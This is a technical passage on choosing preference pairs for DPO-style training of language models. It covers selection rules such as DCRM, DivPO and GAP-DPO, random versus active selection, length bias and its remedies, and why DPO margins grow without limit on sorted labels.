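Stricter selection gave better results with less training. When $\beta_{\text{rs}}$ is near zero, the rule keeps only the one or two of the 15 pairs whose gap is at or near the maximum, so it is almost the same as best-versus-worst selection. That setting had the highest accuracy and used about a tenth of the pairs. The three strictest settings differ by less than a point, which is probably within noise, so random acceptance did not clearly improve accuracy. It may have helped reduce unnecessary reasoning, which was rarest at $\beta_{\text{rs}} = 0.1$.

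The worst response in this task is usually a wrong tool call, possibly after long reasoning, and the model should learn to avoid that. Wide gaps are less clearly useful in open-ended chat, where the worst answer may just be broken. Ge and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, so their results don't establish whether wide gaps help in general preference tuning.

The loss mattered even more than the selection. All the models in the table were trained with an extra loss term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response, like the fine-tuning term in BoNBoN. Without this term, at $\beta_{\text{rs}} = 0.1$, accuracy fell from 89.24% to 63.82% and the model reasoned before every answer.

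Ada-RS also has a version for reinforcement learning, which accepts single responses. It standardizes the rewards within each group and accepts a response with probability $\min(e^{z/\beta_{\text{rs}}}, 1)$, where $z$ is the standardized reward, so it always accepts responses above the mean. On the toy pool with $\beta_{\text{rs}} = 1$, the trainer would keep A to E every time, F and G 67% of the time, and H 11% of the time. This version is closer to RSO because it removes bad responses, but it doesn't favor A over E, so the accepted responses don't follow the KL-optimal policy.

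## Pairing by similarity, diversity or information value

In the toy pool, F and G have the same score. Suppose F is almost a copy of A with one wrong fact, while G makes the same mistake in a different format and tone. A rule based only on rewards treats A over F and A over G alike, because both pairs have a margin of 1.5. But training on A over F can only teach the model to avoid the mistake, while training on A over G could also teach it to prefer A's format and tone. Some pairing rules therefore use the text of the responses as well as their scores.

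### Pairs that differ in quality and little else

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, give two examples of how irrelevant differences can do harm. In the first, they trained Llama-2-7B on pairs in which a Gemma model wrote every chosen response and a weaker Mistral model wrote every rejected one. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, and the trained model used more emojis and bold text, as the Gemma responses did. In the second, the chosen responses were human solutions to GSM8K problems and the rejected ones were the model's own attempts. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model wrote repetitive, meaningless calculations.

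Their remedy is to divide the reward margin by a measure of how different the two responses are. They call the result the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_w-r_l)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

The edit distance $e$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The other distance, $p$, is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. On the toy pool, the numerator is 0.45 for the pair A and H, and 0.32 for the pair A and F. A and F therefore get the higher DCRM if the distance between them is less than about 70% of the distance between A and H.

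Best-of-N² pairing computes DCRM for every pair and trains on the highest-scoring one. The name refers to the N² cross-model pairs that result when two models write N responses each. Huang and Goyal sampled five responses per model to UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with ArmoRM. The table compares the length-controlled win rates of models trained on the pairs with the widest reward margins and models trained on the pairs with the highest DCRM.

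| Source of responses | Pairing rule | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained) | – | 12.57 | 14.15 | 16.07 |
| The model being trained | Widest margin | 22.36 | 22.80 | 27.03 |
| | Highest DCRM | 22.41 | 24.77 | 28.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Widest margin | 15.49 | 19.43 | 22.96 |
| | Highest DCRM | 17.42 | 21.73 | 26.71 |
| Two other models | Widest margin | 16.20 | 21.72 | 24.41 |
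| | Highest DCRM | 16.82 | 24.53 | 26.14 |

Most of the gains are small enough to be noise on their own, but all nine go in the same direction. They average about one point when the model trains on its own samples and about two points otherwise. The smaller gain makes sense because responses from a single model already resemble each other in style.

DCRM does not measure how good the chosen response is. When Huang and Goyal trained Llama-3.2-1B on responses from the larger Llama-3-8B, paired by the ordinary widest-margin rule, the win rate reached 27.81%. The best pairs from the small model's own samples had three times the average DCRM but gave a win rate of only 24.77%. The quality of the chosen responses evidently mattered more than how closely the pairs matched. Across all their datasets, though, average DCRM correlated more strongly with the gain in win rate (0.59) than the reward margin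 alone did (0.43).

The edit distance grows with length, so the rule favors pairs of short responses. Two unrelated texts of 400 tokens are about four times as far apart as two unrelated texts of 100 tokens. Dividing by length would fix this. It isn't clear that the edit distance helps, though. When Huang and Goyal removed it from the formula for Llama-2-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.41% to 24.04%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 16.07% to 14.61%. Removing the reward margin lowered the length-controlled win rate to 14.81%, so similarity is useful only alongside a difference in quality. Training on two very similar responses can also make both less likely.

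### A rare good answer against a common bad one

Preference tuning tends to make a model's responses less varied. When Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person, more than 10% of the responses used the name Astrid. Their method, DivPO, encourages variety by pairing a good response that the model rarely writes with a bad one that it often writes.

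The trainer first sets a percentage $\rho$ of the range between the highest and lowest rewards in the pool. Responses within that distance of the top form the set $Y_c$, and those within the same distance of the bottom form $Y_r$. With $D$ for a measure of diversity, the pair is

$$y_w=\arg\max_{y\in Y_c} D(y),\qquad y_l=\arg\min_{y\in Y_r} D(y).$$

At $\rho=0$, this is best-versus-worst selection. At $\rho=30\%$, the top set in the toy pool is A, B and C, so B becomes the chosen response if it is the rarest of the three. The bottom set contains only H, because H widens the range so much that no other response is near it. Without H, the top set would be A and B, and the bottom set would be E, F and G. An outlier can therefore leave only one candidate for the rejected response.

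Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of diversity. A response counts as diverse if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are uncommon in the other responses, or if a language model picks it as the most unusual. They used $\beta=0.1$ and the ordinary DPO loss.

This works because the policy that minimizes the DPO loss favors responses that are chosen more often than they are rejected. With DivPO, those are the responses the reference model rarely writes, so training flattens the distribution.

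For the invented people, the model had to give a name, a city and an occupation in a fixed format. Every correctly formatted answer had a reward of 1, so the two responses in a DivPO pair had the same reward and differed only in how common they were. Some extra pairs paired a correctly formatted answer with a badly formatted one. Diversity is the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes.

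| Training | Diversity | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, pairs made in advance | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, pairs made in advance | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, fresh pairs at every step | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, fresh pairs at every step | 54.1% | 99.8% |

With fresh pairs, DivPO's answers were more than six times as diverse as DPO's, and the average ArmoRM scores were almost equal. The untrained model's 24.1% probably overstates its diversity, because the model gave fewer than half as many valid answers and repeats are less common in a smaller sample.

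Fresh pairs may also suit DivPO because the trainer can measure rarity again at every step. If the trainer picks the pairs only once, the labels keep favoring the same rare responses even after training has made them common.

In a task with graded rewards, greater diversity came with lower quality scores. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model to list five words for a story with a given title, building each preference pair from 100 sampled lists. At $\rho=30\%$, the model's lists contained 74.6% more unique words than those of a model trained with DPO, and their average ArmoRM score was 6.4% lower. When the untrained Llama model wrote a one-paragraph story from each list, the stories contained only 15% more unique words than those written from the DPO model's lists, and scored 2.3% lower. Raising $\rho$ to 50% increased the stories' advantage in unique words to 30%, but their score was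 6.7% lower than DPO's. ArmoRM both selected the pairs and measured quality, so these figures may understate the loss for human readers.

A measure of diversity can also favor certain lengths. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) re-implemented DivPO for five-sentence stories, with entropy as the measure, and the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Their entropy measure was probably an average per token, since a sum would have favored long stories. For the word lists, Lanchantin and colleagues summed each response's log-probabilities, which favors long responses because every extra token makes a text less probable.

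To remove the length bias, Deshpande and colleagues had the model write each story and then redraft it with less repetition. They kept a pair only if the redraft was more diverse than the original, had a higher ArmoRM score, and differed in length by no more than five words. The redraft also had to score at least as well as the median first draft. This reduced the average difference in length to 1.35 words. Training on 3,000 such pairs increased diversity on four creative tasks, while quality rose slightly on some and fell slightly on others.

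### Utility gap times gradient size

A pair is useful if a training step on it brings the model closer to the trainer's goal. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive a pairing rule, GAP-DPO, from this idea. They want a model to write like a particular user, and they measure success by a utility $q$ that scores each response.

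Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\hat m$ the implicit margin. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $\beta\,\sigma(-\hat m)(g^+-g^-)$. For the same two responses, the direction that raises expected utility fastest is roughly $q^+g^++q^-g^-$. The dot product of these two directions estimates how much the step improves utility. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are perpendicular and equally long, with squared length $C$, the product simplifies to

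$$C\beta\,\sigma(-\hat m)\,(q^+-q^-).$$

GAP-DPO scores each pair by its utility gap times $\sigma(-\hat m)$, the weight DPO puts on the pair's gradient, and trains on the highest-scoring pair.

At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so the rule amounts to best-versus-worst selection. To get different pairs, the trainer has to take the implicit margins from another model, such as an earlier checkpoint. Suppose that model had learned the toy scores exactly and the rewards served as utilities. A and H would score 0.14, and A and E would score 0.27. Scores would be highest for pairs with a margin near 1.3, where the responses differ meaningfully in reward but the model can't yet separate them easily.

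Jin and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-2-7B with ten responses per prompt. They used ROUGE as the utility, measuring each response's word overlap with what the user had written. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on test prompts.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | News headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO, highest versus lowest implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
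| DPO, widest utility gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| DPO, GAP-DPO | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the utility gap. The gradient weight adds little except on news headlines. The comparison also favors both utility rules, because they select pairs with the same measure that the test uses, while the rule based on implicit rewards does not use it. Choosing new pairs after every epoch brought no clear benefit.

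The GAP-DPO formula assumes that the two responses' gradients are perpendicular. If they overlap, with cosine $c$, the formula gains a factor of $1-c$. Similar responses have similar gradients, so at an equal utility gap a step on a similar pair achieves less. This conflicts with DCRM, which favors similar pairs. However, the formula estimates the immediate gain on one prompt, while DCRM is meant to keep the model from learning irrelevant habits that carry over to other prompts.

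### Which comparisons to pay for

Responses are cheap to generate but expensive for human annotators to label. The trainer can sample a large pool but has to choose which pairs to send to annotators before any responses have been scored. Han and colleagues treat this as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to make when their number is limited.

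Their criterion combines two matrices. The first, $I$, describes how much the policy's behavior changes if training gets the parameters slightly wrong in a given direction. The second, $\Sigma_D$, is the information matrix. It describes how much the comparisons reveal about each direction when the trainer picks pairs according to a design $D$, which sets how often each pair comes up. A comparison is informative about a direction if a small change in that direction would noticeably alter the implicit margin between the two responses. With $n$ labels, the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most about

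$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

up to a constant. ($\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is essentially the inverse of $\Sigma_D$.) Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of training on the same comparisons could do much better.

Suppose there are only two directions, each comparison informs one of them, and errors in the first count nine times as much. If a share $s$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the criterion is $9/s+1/(1-s)$. An even split gives 20, while the best split, with three quarters of the labels on the first direction, gives 16. The best split therefore needs 20% fewer labels for the same result. It still gives a quarter of the labels to the second direction because the error there would otherwise grow too large.

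The exact criterion depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown in advance. Han and colleagues use the reference model instead, and their guarantee weakens the further the optimal policy is from the reference model. This version needs no rewards, so a trainer can use it on unscored responses.

Near-copies are poor comparisons by this criterion, again unlike in DCRM. The theory assumes that irrelevant differences don't bias the labels, so the model can learn to ignore them over many comparisons. In Huang and Goyal's example, the emojis were nearly always in the chosen response, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

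The first test with a language model used GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters, to write film reviews in the style of the IMDb dataset. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. For each of 175 prompts, the model wrote eight candidates, and the design picked one pair. Training on these pairs gave a higher reward than training on two arbitrary responses per prompt, at a similar KL divergence. With two responses per prompt, using the design to pick 175 prompts out of 1,000 also worked better than taking the first 175.

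The second test used Pythia-2.8B and the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH data. Han and colleagues trained on 80,400 or 96,480 of them, picked by the design or arbitrarily. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, and the models trained on the design's picks had the higher win rate at all three sampling temperatures. Since the pairs already existed, this mainly tested which prompts to use.

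Arbitrary pairs are a weak baseline. Neither test compares the design with a rule based on the model's uncertainty, or with a simple rule such as picking the two least similar responses. The results show that the design can beat arbitrary pairing, but a much simpler rule might do as well.

### Random pairs as a rival

Even random selection can be hard to beat. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with active preference learning, which chooses the comparisons that are supposed to be most informative. Their version first picks the prompts whose responses from the policy have the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on fresh samples, using three tasks and several judges, and ran each setting with three random seeds. The same judge labeled the training pairs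 and determined the win rate against the starting model.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 model as the judge. For example, when the full GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B, the average win rate was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

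The extra time is a strong objection when a reward model labels the pairs, but it matters less when humans do. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per cycle, and saving even a few human labels could cover that cost.

Active selection's one advantage seemed to be stability. Oh and colleagues tracked each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks and found that some runs collapsed. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection lowered accuracy by an average of about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, while active selection barely lowered it. In one example with Beaver, a safety reward model, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps, and by step 500 every answer was empty. The win rate still rose above 70%, so Beaver evidently scored empty answers higher than many real ones.

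This advantage looks less certain in the full results. The table lists every setting in which either method lost more than nine points of accuracy on average, with standard deviations over the three seeds. DeBERTa is an older, weak reward model, and Skywork is a strong one.

| Task and judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
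| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 ± 17.9 | −0.7 ± 0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.4 ± 15.8 | −9.5 ± 14.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 ± 17.1 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |

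The standard deviations are so large that most of these averages probably reflect one run that lost 25 to 30 points and two that lost almost nothing. If so, about six of the 81 random runs and three of the 81 active ones collapsed, a difference that chance could easily produce. Active selection avoided the collapses on the harmlessness task but did not reliably prevent them elsewhere.

### Why the two results differ

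Han and colleagues found a benefit from choosing pairs carefully, and Oh and colleagues mostly did not, which may be mainly because their selection rules differ. Oh and colleagues call their method uncertainty-based, but its second stage picks pairs that the policy already separates by a wide implicit margin. Such pairs did worse than random ones in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, so the result for active selection is not surprising. The information-matrix criterion also evaluates the whole set of comparisons together, so it discourages pairs that repeat each other, whereas a rule that scores each pair separately does not.

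The label budget probably matters too. The predicted shortfall is proportional to $1/n$, so a better design reduces it much more with 175 labels than with the roughly 10,000 pairs that Oh and colleagues seem to have used in each run. But the design also won on HH with more than 80,000 pairs, so the budget can't be the whole explanation.

Oh and colleagues point to the strength of modern models, which may need so little steering that almost any sample of their responses will do. Pythia-2.8B is about as large as Llama-3.2-3B, so size alone doesn't distinguish the experiments, but Pythia is older and had much less training, which left it more to learn. Nobody seems to have tested the information-matrix criterion on a current model, or against the smallest-margin rule of Yang and colleagues. Until someone does, a trainer with a modern model and a cheap judge has little reason to use active selection,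 while one who can collect only a few hundred human labels has more reason to try it.

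## Length drift

Reward models and judges tend to score longer answers slightly higher. Pairing responses by score therefore makes the chosen response longer than the rejected one on average, so the model learns to write longer answers whether or not they are better.

### How selection widens the length gap

Suppose that reward and length are jointly normal within a pool, with correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_L$. A response with reward $r$ then has an expected length of

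$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid r]=\mu_L+\rho\,\sigma_L\,\frac{r-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The rest of the variation in length is independent of reward, so selecting by reward doesn't affect it. Subtracting the rejected response's expected length from the chosen one's gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L_w-L_l]=\rho\,\sigma_L\,\frac{r_w-r_l}{\sigma_r}.$$

The length gap is the reward gap in standard deviations, times the correlation between reward and length, times the standard deviation of length. The table shows the length gap for a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 100 tokens.

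| Pairing rule | Reward gap (standard deviations) | Expected length gap (tokens) | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair, or all pairs | 1.13 | 34 | 60% |
| All pairs at least one standard deviation apart | 1.83 | 55 | 66% |
| Best versus worst of 5 | 2.33 | 70 | 69% |
| Best versus worst of 8 | 2.85 | 85 | 73% |
| Best of 200 versus worst of 5 | 3.91 | 117 | 80% |
| Best versus worst of 200 | 5.49 | 165 | 89% |

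The scorer is the same in every row, but the length gap between the best and worst responses more than doubles when the number of responses rises from five to 200. Length also becomes a more reliable cue. With 200 responses, a model could identify the chosen response 89% of the time by picking the longer one.

Xiao and colleagues' results don't show answers getting longer as the pool grows. With five responses per prompt, their raw win rate was 2.6 points above the length-controlled one, and with 400 the two were almost equal. If larger pools had made the answers longer, this difference should have grown. Perhaps ArmoRM's scores hardly rose with length in those pools, or the very worst answers were long and repetitive, a case the normal model doesn't cover.

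Some lengthening comes from the objective itself. Under the same assumptions, the KL-optimal policy's answers are longer than the reference model's by $\rho\,\sigma_L\,\sigma_r/\beta$ on average. If the rewards have the same spread as the toy scores, the difference is 50 tokens at $\beta=0.5$.

### DPO's own tendency to lengthen answers

DPO can lengthen answers by far more than the length gap in its training pairs, as Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human-labeled pairs. In Anthropic's HH data, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a gap of only about 5% of a standard deviation. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and lower values of $\beta$ made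 them longer still. On HH at $\beta=0.1$, this growth happened within the first tenth of an epoch.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues compared implicit rewards with response lengths. The two were at most weakly related for responses in the dataset, but for the trained model's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). The model had extended a slight pattern in the data to answers much longer than those it had trained on.

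*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss itself is sensitive to length. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a shift of 0.01 per token changes the sum by 4 for a 400-token response and by 2 for a 200-token one. Long responses can therefore move the implicit margin more easily.

Balancing lengths in the training pairs may therefore not be enough to keep answers from getting longer. The problem is probably milder with on-policy samples, because the model trains on answers of the length it writes, at least at the start of each round.

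### Drift over several rounds

Repeated rounds of training can compound the effect. Each new round samples from a model that already writes longer answers. If the lengths of those answers also vary more, the same correlation produces a wider length gap between chosen and rejected responses.

In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and was trained with DPO on the best and the worst. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, and sampled two responses per prompt from the second round on. *MaPPO* (2025) compares ordinary iterative DPO with a method that scales the rejected response's term in the loss according to the reward gap.

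The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 results. Lengths are probably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit, although *MaPPO* calls them tokens.

| Model and training | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 9.94 | – | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarding round of DPO | 15.38 | – | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.44 | – | 2,552 |
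| OpenChat 7B, before DPO | 12.4 | 17.7 | 1,376 |
| After three rounds of DPO | 57.6 | 45.5 | 5,600 |
| After three rounds, with a length penalty in the loss | 50.3 | 50.5 | 2,045 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, iterative DPO | 57.0 | 33.8 | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MaPPO | 62.1 | 39.1 | 3,100 |

In the self-rewarding experiment, the raw win rate doubled while the answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might explain part of the gain, but the length-controlled win rate did not yet exist. They also compared answers to 50 prompts by hand and preferred those from the later models, but people can favor long answers too.

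The OpenChat model's answers became four times as long, and Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition in them. Its length-controlled win rate still rose from 17.7% to 45.5%, so the training did more than lengthen the answers. On Arena-Hard, three rounds of training without the penalty gave a lower score than a single round (18.1% against 22.1%).

Length correction lowers the Qwen scores by about 23 points for both methods. MaPPO improved on iterative DPO without giving longer answers, but its answers were still long.

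*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scorer matters by comparing two kinds trained on the same preference data. One gives each response a single reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the other compares responses along several dimensions. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct after three rounds of SPPO or GPO, two iterative methods that fit the policy to estimated win rates instead of training on selected pairs. Each cell gives the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length.

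| Method and scorer size | Single reward | Several dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1 / 40.0 / 2,136 | 45.6 / 36.1 / 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9 / 42.6 / 1,948 | 41.6 / 39.5 / 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2 / 42.2 / 2,151 | 48.3 / 37.7 / 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6 / 40.4 / 1,969 | 41.5 / 39.0 / 3,249 |

In all four rows, switching to the second scorer made answers longer, raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled win rate. Anyone looking only at raw win rates would choose the wrong scorer each time. But the same 8B scorer did not always lead to long answers. With reinforcement learning that standardized each dimension separately, the average length was 1,600 and the length-controlled win rate was 56.5%.

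### Choosing the shorter of several good answers

The toy pool uses invented response lengths to show how the remedies work. The lengths have a standard deviation of 96 tokens and a correlation of 0.32 with reward.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Tokens | 400 | 250 | 360 | 200 | 480 | 180 | 310 | 260 |

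Best-versus-worst selection pairs A with H, so the chosen response is 140 tokens longer than the rejected one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a rule that treats responses with similar scores as equally good. Like DivPO, the rule forms a top and a bottom tier, each covering a share $q$ of the range of scores. The shortest response in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. In the toy pool, at $q=0.2$, B replaces A as the chosen response, and the new pair, B over H, has a margin of 2.6 and almost equal lengths.

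Over the experiment's four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses per prompt and scored each one up to 11 times. The table shows the results of changing only the fourth round's rule, in a version that did not train the model's judging. Lengths are in characters.

| Fourth-round rule | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the fourth round) | 34.59 | 34.87 | 1,967 |
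| $q=0$ (best versus worst) | 36.11 | 34.68 | 2,063 |
| $q=0.1$ | 35.37 | 35.49 | 2,005 |
| $q=0.3$ | 31.95 | 35.83 | 1,806 |
| Simple filter at a length of 2,500 | 33.33 | 32.90 | 1,982 |

The rule clearly controls length, but the evidence that it also improves quality is weak. Between $q=0$ and $q=0.3$, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.2 points, which could be noise, and the raw win rate fell by 4.2 points. The best width also depends on the setup. When training also improved the model's judging, the fourth round needed $q=0.4$ to bring the average length down to 2,003.

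The rule discards almost no prompts, but it can narrow the reward margin. The margin is guaranteed to be at least $1-2q$ of the full range, which is 80% at $q=0.1$ but only 20% at $q=0.4$. Without H, the toy pool at $q=0.3$ would give B over E, with a margin of 0.7 instead of the 1.5 between the best and worst responses. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a third of labels at that margin would be wrong. The rejected response would also be nearly twice as long as the chosen one, so the rule can push the model toward short responses more strongly than the original pair pushed it toward long ones.

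### Subtracting a length penalty

The trainer can also subtract a length penalty $\alpha L$ from each reward before choosing the best and worst responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this method with implicit rewards as the scores. It sets $\alpha$ so that the chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same average length across the dataset. Finding this $\alpha$ requires rebuilding the pairs with different values, but no training runs.

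In the normal model, the right penalty has a simple formula. The adjusted reward $r-\alpha L$ is uncorrelated with length when

$$\alpha=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_L}.$$

Selecting by the adjusted reward gives an expected length gap of zero for any pool size. The average reward margin is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, a drop of about 5% at a correlation of 0.3 and 29% at 0.7. No prompts are dropped unless the trainer also sets a minimum margin. In the toy pool, the penalty is 0.28 points per 100 tokens, which puts B just ahead of A, so the selected pair is again B over H.

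A single length penalty for the whole dataset doesn't suit every prompt. If the answers to an essay prompt had a standard deviation of 400 tokens, the toy pool's penalty would vary by 1.1 points, more than the rewards, which vary by 0.84. The trainer would then mostly choose the shortest essays. The average length gap across the dataset could still be zero if the chosen responses to other prompts were too long. Estimating the penalty separately for groups of similar prompts would reduce this problem.

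### Matching the lengths within a pair

A filter can exclude pairs whose responses differ greatly in length. In their recipe for LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues drop a pair if one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. They don't report how many pairs this removes or how the model performs without the filter.

The share of pairs the filter discards depends on how much response lengths vary. Suppose lengths follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a third of the mean, and log length has a correlation of 0.3 with reward. The filter would then keep about 59% of best-versus-worst pairs from pools of four responses, the size used for LLM-jp-4, but only 37% from pools of 200.

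The filter also leaves some of the bias in place, because it treats longer chosen responses and longer rejected responses alike. In the same calculation, the chosen response would still be longer in 59% of the remaining pairs from pools of four and 74% of those from pools of 200.

*SERL* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that gives a response more credit for beating a longer response than for beating a shorter one. It counts a comparison only if the ratio of the two lengths is within a band around 1, then multiplies the winner's credit by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 250-token answer that beats a 300-token one gets 1.2 points, while the 300-token answer would get 0.83 for winning. A DPO trainer could weight each pair by the same ratio.

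When the length filter rejects a pair, searching the pool for another is less wasteful than dropping the prompt. In the toy pool, the filter rejects the pair of A and H because A is 1.54 times as long as H. Of the 27 pairs with a winner, however, 15 pass the filter, and B over H has the widest margin among them. A much tighter band, such as the five-word limit that Deshpande and colleagues used for short stories, would usually require a larger pool or rewriting the responses to fit.

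The alternative is to keep the pairs unchanged and modify the loss, for example by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, or by adding a length term to DPO.

### When length is part of quality

All of these remedies can remove useful information, because a longer answer is sometimes better. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a judge graded research plans against a list of requirements. Reinforcement learning made the plans much longer, partly because a longer plan is likely to meet more of the requirements and partly because judges favor length. To counter this, the training let the model reason for as long as it needed but penalized final plans above a strict length limit. The equivalent for preference pairs would be to request the same length for every response in a pool, so that the scores reflect how well each response uses that length.

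Shortening worked solutions may also make them less accurate. In the OpenChat experiment, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round, which had no length penalty, to 66.4% after the second, which had one. The second round also switched from existing responses to the model's own samples, so the penalty may not be the cause. The drop is still a reason to check math accuracy as well as chat win rates when penalizing length.

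On safety prompts, the better response can be the shorter one. A good refusal may take 60 tokens and a harmful answer 400. A filter with a maximum length ratio of 1.5 would exclude that pair, although the model should be trained on that comparison. The LLM-jp-4 recipe mentions no exception for safety prompts. A length penalty would keep the pair and widen its margin, but it would also favor answers that broke off early. With the toy pool's penalty, a 40-token fragment would gain about 0.7 points relative to a response of average length.

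Human ratings can help separate useful length from padding. If the scorer's correlation with length is 0.3 and the correlation for careful human ratings is 0.1, about two thirds of the penalty needed to eliminate the scorer's correlation would remove only the excess. This works only if the raters don't favor length themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest training a reward model to detect verbosity and penalizing that instead of length, since a long answer isn't necessarily wordy.

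## Training stability

Even when preference pairs contain no length bias, the way they are selected can cause problems in DPO training. The implicit margins can grow without limit, a few incorrect labels can dominate the gradient, or the chosen responses can become less likely than they were before training.

### Why sorted labels have no finite optimum

Suppose one response wins a comparison with probability $p$, and let $m$ be the policy's implicit margin in its favor. The average DPO loss on the pair, $L(m)$, is then the same as the soft-label loss with $p$ as the target, and its slope is

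$$L'(m)=\sigma(m)-p.$$

The slope is zero at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of winning. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the same for a whole distribution of comparisons in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If the labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward margin, so training has a definite end point. The implicit margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, so that difference settles at the reward margin divided by $\beta$. For A and B, whose rewards differ by 0.4, it would be 4 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.8 at $\beta=0.5$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

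Sorting the responses by score sets $p$ to 1. The slope of the loss becomes $\sigma(m)-1$, which is negative at every margin, so the loss keeps falling as the two responses move further apart. The optimal margin is therefore infinite for every value of $\beta$, both for D over E and for A over H. $\beta$ only affects how soon training slows down. The gradient weight drops to about 5% at an implicit margin of 3, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 30 at $\beta=0.1$ and 300 at $\beta=0.01$.

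Most recipes stop training early, often after a single epoch. This works because the margin grows slowly. In an idealized case where a pair's gradient keeps the same size and direction, $m+e^m$ grows by a fixed amount per step, so reaching a margin of 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as reaching 3. The drawback is that the policy's final distance from the reference model depends on the learning rate and the number of pairs as well as on $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that works with one pair per prompt may let the policy move much further with 27 pairs.

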